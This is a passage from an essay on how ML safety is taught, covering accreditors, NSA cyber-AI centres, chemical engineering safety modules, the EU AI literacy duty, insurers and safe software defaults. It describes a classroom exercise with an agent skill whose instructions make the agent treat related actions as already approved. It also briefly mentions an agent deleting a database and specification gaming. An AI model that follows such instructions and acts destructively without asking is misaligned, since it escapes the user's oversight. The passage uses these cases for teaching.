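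This would show whether students had learned a skill and could use it when asked. To find out whether they used it unprompted, researchers would have to track them after they started work. ML has an advantage over medicine here, because software companies routinely record who changed the code, which tests they ran and what permissions they gave an agent. If employers and staff agreed, researchers could check those records instead of asking people what they had done.

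The same trial could test the influence of senior colleagues. A large company could randomly assign its teams to four groups, training new recruits in one, team leaders in another, both in a third and nobody in the fourth. If recruits worked more safely only where their leaders had also been trained, a requirement that covered degrees alone would achieve little.

Testing a compulsory rule is harder, because an accreditor cannot easily impose it on a random half of its programmes. But it could introduce the rule in stages and choose at random which programmes go first. Even without a staged introduction, universities could give students the planted-fault exercise now, while ABET's criteria for AI degrees have no safety clause. If ABET later added one, researchers could compare results from before and after the change. Chemical engineering departments did not collect such baseline results before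 2011.

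## How universities adopt safety content without a mandate

Universities sometimes teach students about the dangers of a technology when no accreditor or licensing board requires it. If such teaching regularly reached ordinary students, ML could largely do without the institutions that medicine and chemical engineering relied on. Computer security has a long record of voluntary adoption under conditions much like ML's. Programmers need no licence, attackers keep changing their methods, and many people in the field taught themselves.

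### The NSA's centres of excellence

In May 1999 the US National Security Agency (NSA) began to recognise universities that taught computer security to a set standard. The programme started with seven universities, according to 104.7 WONK FM's *NSA's National Centers of Academic Excellence Celebrate 20th Anniversary* (2019). The NSA counted 106 in September 2009, and the Department of War's chief information officer reported more than 490 by April 2026 (DoW CIO, 2026).

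No law makes a university apply for the designation. The main attractions are money and prestige. According to CAE Community, the network of designated institutions, they can compete for grants and apply to join a federal scholarship programme. Fordham University in New York, for example, has a $4.1 million grant for scholarships. The director of its cybersecurity centre told Fordham Now, the university's news site, that its graduates get preferential treatment from the government and that private employers also value the designation. The director has an interest in promoting the designation, but a university that believed these claims would have good reason to apply.

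In return, the university has to show what it teaches. NSA's *National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity* requires every centre to have at least one approved programme of study, a set of courses that leads to a degree or certificate. For programmes that combine AI and security, NSA's draft *Program Validation Requirements and Application Process For Cyber AI Programs of Study* (2024) requires the university to match its courses to "knowledge units", which are groups of related topics and learning outcomes. Electives do not count, because students could skip them. The university must also submit recent syllabuses, lab instructions, at least three student transcripts and six samples of student work. Reviewers from other universities and federal agencies then assess the application.

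The NSA can also revise its requirements fairly quickly. In June 2025 it issued a new version for cyber defence programmes, *Designation/Re-designation Requirements and Application Process For CAE-Cyber Defense (CAE-CD)* (2025), which took effect in January 2026.

The scheme's reach is limited because the NSA approves a programme of study rather than everything a department teaches. An approved programme can be a minor or a certificate. Suppose 300 students a year graduate in computer science at a university and 30 of them complete the approved certificate. The university is a national centre of excellence, but the NSA has checked only what those 30 had to study.

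### A designation for AI and security

The newest designation, Cyber AI, is open only to universities that are already centres for cyber defence or cyber operations, according to CAE Community's *The National CAE in Cybersecurity Program*. When Fordham announced its designation, it was one of seven universities to hold one. The 2024 draft offered two kinds of programme, one on protecting AI systems and one on using AI to protect other systems.

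| Knowledge units | Protecting AI systems | Using AI for security |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and security basics | IT components, security foundations, scripting, mathematics | The same four |
| AI basics | AI governance, law and ethics; AI fundamentals; ML fundamentals | The same three |
| Core | Computer science foundations, advanced mathematics, securing the AI lifecycle, ML algorithms, deep learning, adversarial learning | Networking, network defence, AI for security assessment |
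| One of two | Model selection and evaluation, or AI risk management | Defensive or offensive uses of AI |

The first kind is far more specific than ABET's new criteria for AI degrees, which do not mention risk or failure. Its students must study adversarial learning, which covers attacks that fool a model or corrupt its training data, and learn how to secure an AI system throughout its life cycle.

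Much of ML safety, however, does not involve attackers. A frozen data feed or a badly chosen training target can harm patients without anyone intending it. AI risk management, the unit that seems most likely to cover such failures, is one of two options, so a university can leave it out. A university can also choose the second kind of programme, which does not require students to take the units on protecting AI systems.

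### Scholarships that depend on government jobs

Part of the designation's value comes from the scholarship programme, CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service. It has existed since 2000 and pays tuition and a stipend to students who promise to work in government cybersecurity (Route Fifty, *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*, 2025). Graduates must work for the government for as long as their scholarship lasted.

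That bargain has become less reliable. Federal agencies withdrew job offers to scholarship holders in 2025 because of budget cuts, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In April 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cancelled its summer internships for scholarship holders, though it had told applicants at a February job fair that it would have 100 places. CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* describes a growing backlog of graduates without posts, some of whom regretted joining. A federal personnel official expected to place nearly all of those eligible within a couple of months.

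The government has nevertheless extended the scheme to AI. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the first awards to 14 universities for scholarships that combine AI and security. Students are supposed to learn both to use AI for defence and to build AI systems that can withstand attacks. A similar scheme for ML safety could start without any licence or accreditor. But as with the existing scheme, nothing would oblige a university to keep teaching the subject if the government stopped hiring and students stopped wanting the scholarships, although existing courses might survive.

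### Security in the ordinary computing degree

Students outside the approved programmes depend on what the ordinary computing degree covers. Employers have long wanted it to cover security, and by 2008 they had urgently asked the task force revising the ACM's curriculum guidelines to treat the subject as compulsory for all computing graduates. The ACM made security a subject area of its own in 2013. Its guidelines were only advisory, but they helped lead ABET to add a security requirement about five years later.

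The rule is weak because ABET requires degrees to cover the principles and practices of security and privacy but prescribes no particular course. Jack Cable, an adviser at CISA, pointed out as a student that 23 of the top 24 American computer science universities let students graduate without a security course. *We Must Consider Software Developers a Key Part of the Cybersecurity Workforce* (Cable, 2024) reports that the number was the same four and a half years later. Counting security courses misses security taught in other courses. Carnegie Mellon, for instance, has taught first-year students about one common security flaw in a required programming course that presents it as a question of correctness.

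Code gives a better idea of what students learn. *How Secure are our Computer Systems Courses?* (Almansoori, Lam and colleagues, 2020) examines the course that teaches how programs use a computer's memory. It is usually taught in C and C++, programming languages that leave many safety checks to the programmer. For example, if a program sets aside memory for 20 characters, the C function strcpy will copy in a longer text without checking that it fits, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. An attacker who chooses the input carefully can make the program run the attacker's instructions. Programmers have known about this flaw, called a buffer overflow, for about four decades.

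The researchers collected about 760,000 lines of code from courses at 16 of the top 20 American research universities. Some came from course websites and some from 253 students who had posted their work online. A program that searches for risky functions found about 22 uses per thousand lines in the instructors' code and 5.5 in the students'. Many of these uses were harmless. The researchers checked 20 random uses of strcpy from each group by hand and judged that an attacker could exploit eight of the students' and at least eight of the instructors'.

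Students also tended to use the same risky functions as their instructors. They may have copied their instructors, or the assignments may have called for those functions. Some students used strncpy, a safer function that lets the programmer limit how much text to copy, but they had apparently not learned why it is safer. They set the limit to the length of the input instead of the size of the available space, so the text could still overflow that space.

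Textbooks offered little help. *Textbook Underflow* (Almansoori, Lam and colleagues, 2021), by the same research team, examined 13 books used for this course at leading universities. The most common risky function was strcpy, but only four books called it unsafe. Seven warned about at least one risky function, and several kept using such functions after warning about them. Only one book made a considerable effort to explain the security problem.

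There are some signs that teaching can help. Students and instructors used strcpy 1,704 times but gets, a similarly dangerous function, only nine times. In their first study, Almansoori and colleagues suggested that textbook warnings about gets might explain the difference. Warnings cannot be the whole explanation, because the team later found textbooks that used gets without one, and the official C standard dropped the function in 2011. A more promising sign came from four universities where students carried out a buffer overflow attack themselves in a lab exercise. At three of the four, students seldom or never used the most dangerous functions in their own code. Four universities are too few to be conclusive, and their assignments also differed.

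The two studies show how little security had entered one basic course at leading universities, two decades after the NSA began its programme. The researchers suspected that many instructors lacked expertise in security. Instructors also avoided safer functions because these are harder to use and would distract beginners. A few who declined to share their course code said they had written it without security in mind. Neither study tests ABET's rule, because the researchers did not compare accredited degrees with others and some of the code probably predates the rule.

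Public appeals have had little visible effect. After Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, called for more security in computer science courses, one specialist saw "a lot of discussion but not much action", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Computer Science Courses Must Teach Cybersecurity to Meet US Government Goals*. The specialist worked for a company that sells security training, but the number of universities without a required course supports the complaint.

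ML could easily repeat this pattern. A university might open an excellent elective on ML safety while its standard ML course kept giving students sample code that reports only a model's average accuracy. Students who copied the sample would not see when a model failed for one group of patients. Changing the sample code would reach every student on the course, including those who don't take the elective.

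### Free modules in chemical engineering

AIChE's SAChE programme offered modules and industry workshops. It did not depend on licences and had no power over any department. Universities joined because they wanted the materials. ML educators could follow this part of the chemical engineering precedent today.

Joining SAChE did not lead most departments to require a course. In the 2012 survey, after 20 years of SAChE, only about a quarter of the departments that replied had a required course. That survey is probably the best measure of voluntary adoption, because ABET had approved its rule only the previous October and departments had had little time to act on it.

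Safety had spread further inside existing courses, where about three-quarters of the departments surveyed covered runaway reactions before the rule. This may be because a lecturer can add a topic to an existing course without asking colleagues to give up a place in the timetable. The same independence makes the topic easy to drop when the lecturer leaves.

*An Initiative on Safety across the Chemical Engineering Curriculum* (Fogler, 2019) describes free materials that fit this pattern, including a homework problem for every core lecture course. Students watch a Chemical Safety Board video about an accident, analyse what happened and do a calculation from the course they are taking. They also draw a bow tie diagram, which shows an accident's possible causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the safeguards in between. Students of reaction engineering study the T2 accident. Lecturers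 need little expertise in safety, because the website also has tutorials and they can request the solutions.

Two departments went further and put safety into courses throughout the degree. Carter and Davis describe in *Never Give Safety a Day Off* how this worked at their own universities, Northeastern and Minnesota Duluth. At Duluth, the department's leaders promoted a principle they called "conservation of life" and gave it the same standing as the conservation of mass and energy. At Northeastern, several lecturers began the change, and two colleagues with process safety experience helped the others write new material. Both departments consulted advisers from industry and agreed on what students should learn. Carter and Davis report that the changes had lasted five years at Northeastern and ten at Duluth.

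They want every course syllabus to include a safety goal, so that each lecturer is responsible for teaching some of it. They think students who learn about safety only in a separate course fail to connect it with the rest of engineering. At Duluth, class discussions and problems solved in class worked best, and SAChE modules used on their own worked least well. If that is typical, a department can adopt free modules and still teach safety badly.

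In contrast, Ford and colleagues' survey found that departments with a separate safety course expected more of their students than departments that only spread the material across other courses. The two findings are compatible, because spreading safety across the degree may work well where colleagues have agreed to do it, as at Duluth, and poorly where a department merely says that safety comes up in several courses. Carter and Davis were also judging reforms at their own departments, and ABET's rule supported both reforms for most or all of their history. The reforms are therefore better evidence of how a willing department can teach safety than of how to persuade a reluctant one.

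### Ethics modules in computing courses

Computing ethics has spread partly in the same way, through short additions to existing courses. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons started Embedded EthiCS at Harvard in 2017. Philosophers, many of them graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, work with a computing course's lecturer to design a module on an ethical problem the course raises. They usually teach it in one class session and set an assignment on it.

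Having philosophers teach the module means that computer scientists do not have to become philosophers. This solves a problem that held back computer security, where many lecturers apparently did not know the subject well enough to teach it. When the module is part of a required course, students also cannot avoid it by choosing a different elective. But someone must pay the philosophers every year, and a university with a small philosophy department, or none, would find the model hard to copy. For ML safety, the equivalent teacher would be a safety engineer, and few computing departments have one nearby.

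Foundations have paid other universities to try similar ideas. In 2018 Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies launched the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, with up to $3.5 million for American universities that put ethics into their computing courses. The first round had 17 winners. An equal share of the full amount would have been about $200,000 each, perhaps enough to employ one postdoctoral researcher for two years, which is long enough to write and test a set of modules. Afterwards the department has to find the money to keep teaching them or persuade its own lecturers to take over.

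A formal requirement can be even less effective than a grant if nobody wants to teach the subject. Yusuf Pisan, who teaches introductory AI at the University of Washington Bothell, writes in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) that ethics was an ABET outcome for the course in 2023 but "in practice nominal". Three years later the course had three class exercises on ethics. Pisan added these while redesigning the course because students could use AI to do most of the assignments.

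### Elective courses on AI safety

Most university courses on AI safety exist because one or two teachers were interested in the subject. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell taught a graduate course on the safety and control of advanced AI at Berkeley in 2018. Max Lamparth, a researcher at Stanford, created an introductory course there. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard in 2025. All three courses were electives, so they mostly attracted students who already had some interest in AI safety.

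Carnegie Mellon, by contrast, teaches hazard analysis within a broader course on putting ML into production. Students who come to learn how to build and run ML products also learn to look for ways those products could hurt people.

A course that depends on one teacher may end when that teacher leaves, because a department that hires for other specialities may have nobody to take over. Some people in the AI safety community also worry that teachers with ties to AI companies might play down the risks of the companies' plans. Others consider such ties acceptable if the teacher tells students that many reasonable people object to what the companies are doing. Chemical engineering has the same problem. Process safety at Davis relied on a Chevron engineer for guest lectures, and although an engineer from industry knows how real plants fail, they may have reasons not to dwell on their employer's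 failures.

### Student reading groups

Students have organised their own teaching where universities offer little. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, ran an eight-week introductory AI safety course in spring 2026, described in its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). Small groups met weekly with an experienced teaching assistant. They covered evidence that models pursue unintended goals, ways of monitoring and testing models, possible catastrophes, and law and policy. A final session covered research and careers.

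Such a group can start without permission from a curriculum committee and can change its reading list every term, which suits a subject in which the evidence changes quickly. The organisers set no work outside the meetings, which makes it easier for busy students to join but leaves little time to practise a method such as HAZOP. None of the listed topics is hazard analysis, although the session on testing models comes close.

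Reading groups reach only students who choose to come, so they cannot make safety an ordinary part of training. But if frontier laboratories recruit heavily from a few universities, even a small group at one of them could reach some of the people who will train the most powerful models. The session on careers would help the group reach them.

Teachers and groups can also use Dan Hendrycks's free textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco that also offers a course based on the book. The chapter on safety engineering draws lessons from aircraft and nuclear power plants and discusses rare events with very large effects. The book gives lecturers a starting point they lacked a few years ago, but good materials alone did not lead most chemical engineering departments to require a course.

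### Safety inside existing AI and security courses

A few teachers have started putting ML safety into courses that students take for other reasons. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) describe an exercise they tried in two security courses at the University of Washington Tacoma. A skill is an add-on for an AI agent. It contains instructions in ordinary language and may also contain a small program.

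Students had to approve, reject or request changes to each of three skills. Each skill's program was harmless, but its instructions or settings were dangerous. One skill was supposed to save users from approving every step of routine maintenance. Its program only looked for certain files and suggested what to do, but its instructions told the agent to treat related actions as already approved. The agent could then do something destructive without asking if it judged the action to be related. A careful student would ask for a list of exactly what the agent may do without permission.

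Students made a first decision on their own, then reconsidered it after running a program that scans skills for known risks. They found it natural to check the code but needed help to ask what they were allowing the agent to do. That question is similar to the one a HAZOP team asks about each part of a plant, and it is directly relevant to accidents such as the deleted database.

Only 11 of the 22 students completed both surveys. They felt more confident afterwards, but Wen and colleagues did not test whether they had become better at judging skills. The exercise takes two class sessions and the materials are free, so another teacher could adopt it with little time or money. However, students need to have taken an introductory security course first, which would rule out many on an ordinary AI degree.

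Pisan's introductory AI course reaches students earlier, preparing them for the university's advanced ML courses. In spring 2026, its 46 students played *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is an AI that gradually takes over everything to make more paperclips. They then wrote a short paper connecting the game to AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same steps, such as gaining resources. Another was specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal but not its purpose.

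The assignment added safety to a standard AI course using one week's homework, and it needed no accreditor, grant or new staff. It taught ideas but did not require students to find faults in a real system. The three ethics exercises covered how teachers and students should use AI, which is a different subject. Pisan makes no claims about how much students learned.

The course also shows how easily voluntary content can disappear. Pisan had planned for students to spend about four weeks building a language model from scratch so that they would understand the tools they were using. Time ran short in the second half of the term, and the class spent it on team projects instead, leaving only an optional reading from the original plan.

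## Ways to reach practitioners outside degree courses

Practitioners who have already graduated or who never studied computing don't benefit from changes to university courses, but employers, conference organisers, insurers and makers of software tools can reach some of them at work. The European Union has also made staff training a legal duty.

### The AI literacy duty in Europe

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers providers, which put AI systems on the market, and deployers, which use them. The duty falls on the organisation, so an employer might be breaking the law if a programmer has never studied the risks of AI, but the programmer would not be. It extends to contractors, and to companies outside the EU that sell their systems there. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026)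 describes it as the first such duty to cover a whole economy.

Organisations originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Literacy here means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way, including awareness of the harm it can cause. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

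The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms. The European Commission had wanted to go further and move the general duty from organisations to itself and the member states. Under the final text, organisations keep the duty and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from before the amendment, sets out the minimum steps. An organisation should make sure its staff understand what AI is and which systems they are using. It should consider whether it builds systems or only uses other people's, and choose training that covers the risks its staff need to know about. Employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements, for example, should learn that it can invent facts. Asking staff to read the instructions is often not enough, but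 no particular course is compulsory. Organisations do not have to test their staff, and an internal record of the training is sufficient.

The guidance is rather lenient about the people who build AI systems. The Commission says employers can "normally" treat people with a degree or experience in AI development as already AI-literate, although they should check that these people know the risks of the particular system. Most American AI majors do not require even an ethics course, so an employer who relies on a degree might be assuming teaching that the person never received.

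National authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4 in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how strict they will be. The EU's AI Office has since acted on other parts of the Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August.

The Commission expected penalties to be more likely where poor training had led to an incident. If so, a company that has not had an incident will feel little pressure. The amendment probably also makes enforcement harder, because an authority can no longer object just because staff know too little.

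### How many employers train their staff

The best figures on uptake come from a representative German survey of about 15,000 workplaces, analysed in *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026). The interviews ran from July to early November 2025, when the original, stricter duty had been in force for five to nine months. About 24 percent of workplaces used generative AI. Of these, 27 percent offered training in it and another 21 percent planned to.

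About half of the workplaces that used generative AI had no training and no plans for any. Some may have tried to comply in other ways, since about half had written or planned to write internal rules for using AI. The survey cannot show how much of the training resulted from the law, because it had not covered generative AI in earlier years and employers also have commercial reasons to train people.

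Among the workplaces using generative AI, 90 percent relied on generally available tools, 16 percent used bought models trained further on their own data, and 6 percent had developed their own model (they could give more than one answer). The training figures are therefore mainly about users, and developers' record could be either good or bad.

A representative survey of 1,005 people also suggests that training is scarce. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, reported in 2025 that 70 percent of employees in the survey were offered no AI training. Many of those employees may not have used AI at work, so this does not mean that 70 percent of employers were breaking the law.

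Existing training may not be about safety. Velasco and colleagues argue that companies mostly teach staff to be productive with AI, whereas the law is meant to ensure that staff understand how it fails. Someone can learn to write excellent prompts without learning to notice a misleading answer. Velasco and colleagues also found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. Employers would struggle to check this themselves, because the validated tests of AI literacy are designed for students and the general public.

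The AI Act has a separate training duty for organisations that use high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and the amendment left it in place. Velasco and colleagues propose that people who oversee these systems should learn to recognise malfunctions and drift, detect bias and judge when to override the system. Their employer would assess and document these skills at least once a year, and again whenever the system changed. Such training could reach people a degree course would miss, such as a nurse who notices that a hospital's new patients differ from earlier ones.

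### Rules for chemical plants and for AI companies

American chemical firms have a stricter training duty, which applies whether or not their engineers are licensed. The federal process safety standard regulates the plant and makes training a condition of running it.

| | Process safety standard | Article 4 since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs training | Employees who operate a covered process | Staff and others who use or operate AI systems for the organisation |
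| Content | The process, its operating procedures, its hazards and emergency operations | For the organisation to decide |
| Timing | Before an employee starts work on the process | Not specified |
| Check on learning | The employer must verify that each employee understood, and record how | None required |
| Refresher | At least every three years | Not specified |

The standard also creates demand for engineers with safety skills. It requires someone on each hazard analysis team to know the method, so a company with nobody who can lead a HAZOP has to train or hire someone. This works even if universities don't teach HAZOP, but only where the standard is enforced and covers the process. It did not cover the step that exploded at T2.

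Laws on frontier AI developers also regulate the company, but they barely address staff training. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not specify what engineers must know about safety. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models cover evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity.

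These laws could still encourage training indirectly, since companies need people to carry out the evaluations. But a company can give that work to a small team of specialists while its other engineers learn nothing about hazards. The Californian law would be closer to the process safety standard if it required the people who design and run a test to help analyse what could go wrong.

An AI company can also impose such a condition on itself. Before releasing a system, developers would have to list the ways it could cause harm, test for them and show the results to a reviewer outside the team. The reviewer could approve the release or send the system back. Developers would therefore have to learn about hazards to finish their work.

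The rule would need to cover more than public releases, because the 2026 testing incidents happened during security exercises and a check only before a product went on sale could have come too late. The rule would also need reviewers with enough authority to delay a release that senior managers wanted. Otherwise, developers would soon learn what to write on the form to get approval.

Employers can influence what people study through job interviews, since programmers already practise the kinds of puzzle that companies set in them. If large employers gave applicants an ML system with hidden faults and asked them to find as many as they could, both graduates and self-taught programmers would have a reason to practise finding faults. Applicants might only memorise the most common ones, so employers would have to keep changing the exercise.

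Release reviews and hiring tests suit large companies better than small ones. In the German survey, 21 percent of workplaces with fewer than ten employees used generative AI, compared with 48 percent of those with at least 200. A small shop that adds a chatbot to its website has nobody to review it independently and may not hire a developer at all, so the shop relies on the chatbot's supplier.

### Impact statements and checklists at NeurIPS

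Conference organisers have some power over researchers, because publications matter for academic careers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest ML conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible benefits and harms. The conference accepted about 1,900 papers that year, so the rule affected thousands of researchers within months, regardless of what they had studied.

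In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the papers to see how authors had responded. They concluded that authors needed better incentives, clearer guidance on what the organisers expected and more open discussion of the results. Many ML researchers had never had to write such a statement, and the requirement did not come with a course on how to write one.

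NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors answer questions about their work, including its limitations, whether others can reproduce it and what harm it might do. They can answer "no" if they give a good reason. The organisers later began rejecting papers without a checklist before review, so nearly all submissions should now include one.

It is harder to know whether authors think carefully about their answers. In 2024 NeurIPS let authors try an AI assistant that checked their answers against their papers, and authors volunteered 234 papers. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) reported in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* that more than 70 percent of those who answered a survey afterwards found the assistant useful, and 70 percent said they would revise their paper or answers.

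This suggests that many first answers had room for improvement, even among authors keen enough to volunteer. But of 52 responses about problems with the assistant, 20 complained that it was inaccurate and 14 that it was too strict. The researchers found that authors could get better ratings by making up justifications. A human reviewer with several papers to read might also miss these inventions.

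Turning ethical principles into technical requirements can produce what Hadley calls a "checklist" mentality, in which people stop reflecting on what they are doing. The timing of the NeurIPS checklist makes this more likely, because authors can fill it in just before the deadline, when the research is finished and they have no time to change it. Chemical engineering students at Davis, by contrast, report on hazards halfway through their design project.

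A conference also cannot reach practitioners who do not publish, including most developers in ordinary companies and researchers whose employers keep their work secret.

### Free courses and fellowships

Anyone with spare time and an internet connection can now study AI safety. BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, runs free online courses in which people read set material and discuss it in small groups. ARENA, also based in London, runs a course lasting several weeks for people who can already program. Its practical exercises, which are free online, cover subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

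Elementary courses can reach very many people. Velasco and colleagues report that more than a million people worldwide have completed Elements of AI, a free course that began in Finland in 2018. Its target was 1 percent of EU citizens, or about 4.5 million people. The British government wants to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, and gives a digital badge to people who finish its free short courses. In Germany, the learning platform AI Campus offers free introductory courses to help organisations comply with Article 4 of the EU AI Act (AI Campus, *EU AI Act*, 2026).

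Introductory courses such as Elements of AI are too basic for someone who builds ML systems. Elements of AI corresponds to the lowest of three literacy levels in Velasco and colleagues' scheme, the level everyone in an organisation should have. Knowing what a neural network is does little to help a developer find a badly chosen training target.

Specialised courses go further, but they have to choose between being open to beginners and giving participants practice. MIT AI Alignment's summer 2026 reading group includes a self-paced introduction to neural networks to help people from other subjects catch up, but sets no work between meetings. ARENA's participants spend much longer writing and testing code, but a beginner could not keep up.

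Fellowship organisers often judge a programme by how many participants later work in AI safety. This number is hard to interpret because people who already want these jobs are the most likely to apply, and organisers select the strongest applicants. Suppose a fellowship accepts 30 people and 20 of them later work in the field. If 15 would have done so anyway, the fellowship added at most five people to the field, and none if those five took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled.

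Organisers could get a better answer by admitting their strongest applicants as usual, then holding a lottery among those close to the borderline. If 60 percent of those admitted by lottery later worked in AI safety, compared with 40 percent of those it turned away, the organisers would need about 100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A programme that drew 20 of 40 borderline applicants each round would need five rounds. It would also have to track down the people it rejected, some of whom might not want to reply.

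Courses meant to reach ordinary practitioners also shouldn't be judged by how many students go on to careers in AI safety. A web developer might take a short course, return to the same job and stop giving an AI agent permission to delete live data. The course would have succeeded without producing a new safety researcher.

### Certificates and insurance

Employers cannot easily tell whether a job applicant knows how to look for hazards, but a certificate could show this. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes the certification process. A person or company applies, an assessor checks whether they meet certain criteria, and a certifier vouches for the result. If customers or employers value the certificate, more people will try to meet the criteria.

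Certificates can fail because holders do not meet the criteria, or because meeting the criteria does not achieve the purpose. Someone might pass a multiple-choice test on hazard analysis by memorising past questions. Another person might know ethical principles very well, as the certificate states, and still miss a frozen data feed. Cihon and colleagues recommend independent assessors who collect their own evidence and repeat their assessments. The assessments should also not be so demanding that they deter competent people from applying.

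Voluntary certificates for individuals have attracted little interest. Hadley reported in 2022 that the ethical AI certificates from the training providers CertNexus and Udemy were short and appeared to have limited uptake. A few years earlier, the optional licensing exam for software engineers had failed for lack of candidates. Developers have little reason to pay for a credential that no employer or customer requires.

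Certificates for organisations have a better record in other fields. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies were more likely to have real environmental practices and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, and better-run companies may be more likely to apply. But a company can gain contracts from a certificate, which gives it a stronger motive to seek one than most individuals have.

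ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI, and Velasco and colleagues note that it includes keeping records of staff competence. An assessor could use those records to check whether developers had learned to analyse hazards. Cihon and colleagues consider ethics training for developers a good criterion for certification because it should keep its value as the technology changes. Training in hazard analysis methods such as HAZOP has the same advantage.

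Velasco and colleagues advise against certificates of AI literacy for now. They argue that a certificate without a validated test would make untested courses look rigorous. This objection is weaker for hazard analysis, where an assessor can plant faults in a system and count how many the candidate finds.

Insurers could create the missing demand for safety training. They could ask companies applying for cover what safety training their developers had received, and charge more if the answer was unsatisfactory. Cyber insurers already ask about staff training and other precautions. To set a fair price, however, an insurer needs to know how much training reduces claims, and the research on safety courses is far too limited to give an estimate.

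Insurers can also decline to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, for use from January 2026. A business whose policy has such an exclusion must pay for the harm itself, so it has a reason to be careful. But the insurer doesn't advise it on what to do, and a small firm may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim.

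### Software defaults

The makers of software tools can protect people who have had no training by choosing safe default settings, because most users do not change them.

PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, used to load saved models in a way that could run harmful code hidden in the file. In January 2025 its developers changed the default so that it loads only the model's numbers and other simple data. Anyone who installed the new version got this protection without needing to know that a model file could be dangerous.

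The new default does not work with every file. When it fails, the user sees an error message that switching it off will probably solve the problem but could let the file run harmful code. A user who has never heard of the danger and wants to get on with the job may switch it off and ignore the warning. Researchers also found a way around the safe setting in earlier versions of PyTorch.

A warning can teach people why something is unsafe. The scikit-learn library used to include a Boston house price dataset that many beginners practised on. One of its variables was based on the proportion of Black residents in each area. In 2021 the library's developers added a warning about the ethical problem, and the following year they removed the data, but anyone who tries to load it still gets an explanation. Beginners who start with a different dataset never see that explanation, and may not think to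 ask how that dataset's variables were chosen.

Documentation templates prompt developers to think about hazards, but cannot make them. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, encourages them to publish a "model card" with standard headings. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 32,111 of these cards. Developers most consistently filled in the section on training, and the sections they most often left out included limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models tended to increase. Developers may therefore benefit from documenting their models better.

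Evaluation software could automatically report a model's error rate for each group of patients as well as the average. In the earlier hospital example, the developers would then see at once that the model did worse on patients over 80. But someone has to specify which groups to compare, and the data may not record the groups that matter.

Safe defaults can replace teaching when a hazard is much the same for everyone and the safe setting rarely interferes with their work. Most developers do not need to understand how a model file can hide harmful code if their software reliably blocks it. They still need to be taught about hazards that depend on what a system is for. The algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs relied on cost, which was a poor measure of illness. No software library could have detected that problem, so the designers needed to question the measure themselves.

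### When agents write the code

AI coding agents can go further than defaults. An agent's maker can instruct it to ask before deleting live data, test a model on different groups of patients, and point out training targets that look doubtful. The agent would then raise these issues with people who have never taken an ML course, including those whom universities cannot reach.

The user still has to judge the answers. If an agent asks whether cost is a good measure of illness, a user who does not understand the question may tell it to continue. Users may also tire of approving every step and install something that removes the protection, like the maintenance add-on in the University of Washington Tacoma exercise.

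People may also trust the agent too much. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Today's agents are far better at programming than that assistant, so people who use them may no longer write less secure code. But users could well remain overconfident, because better code gives them fewer chances to discover that they were wrong.

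A second agent's check helps only if that agent does not share the first one's assumptions. Suppose an agent builds the hospital's warning system assuming that a missing reading means the patient is healthy. If the same agent writes the tests, it may make the same assumption there, and the system will pass. A nurse might know that readings are often missing because the patient is too ill to move to the machine.

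Developers who rely on agents need less practice in avoiding errors in code and more in describing what a system should do, what it must never do and what permissions it needs. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) begins in much the same way, by describing the design intent of each part. People can learn to describe a system this way without being good programmers, so the skill suits short courses at work.

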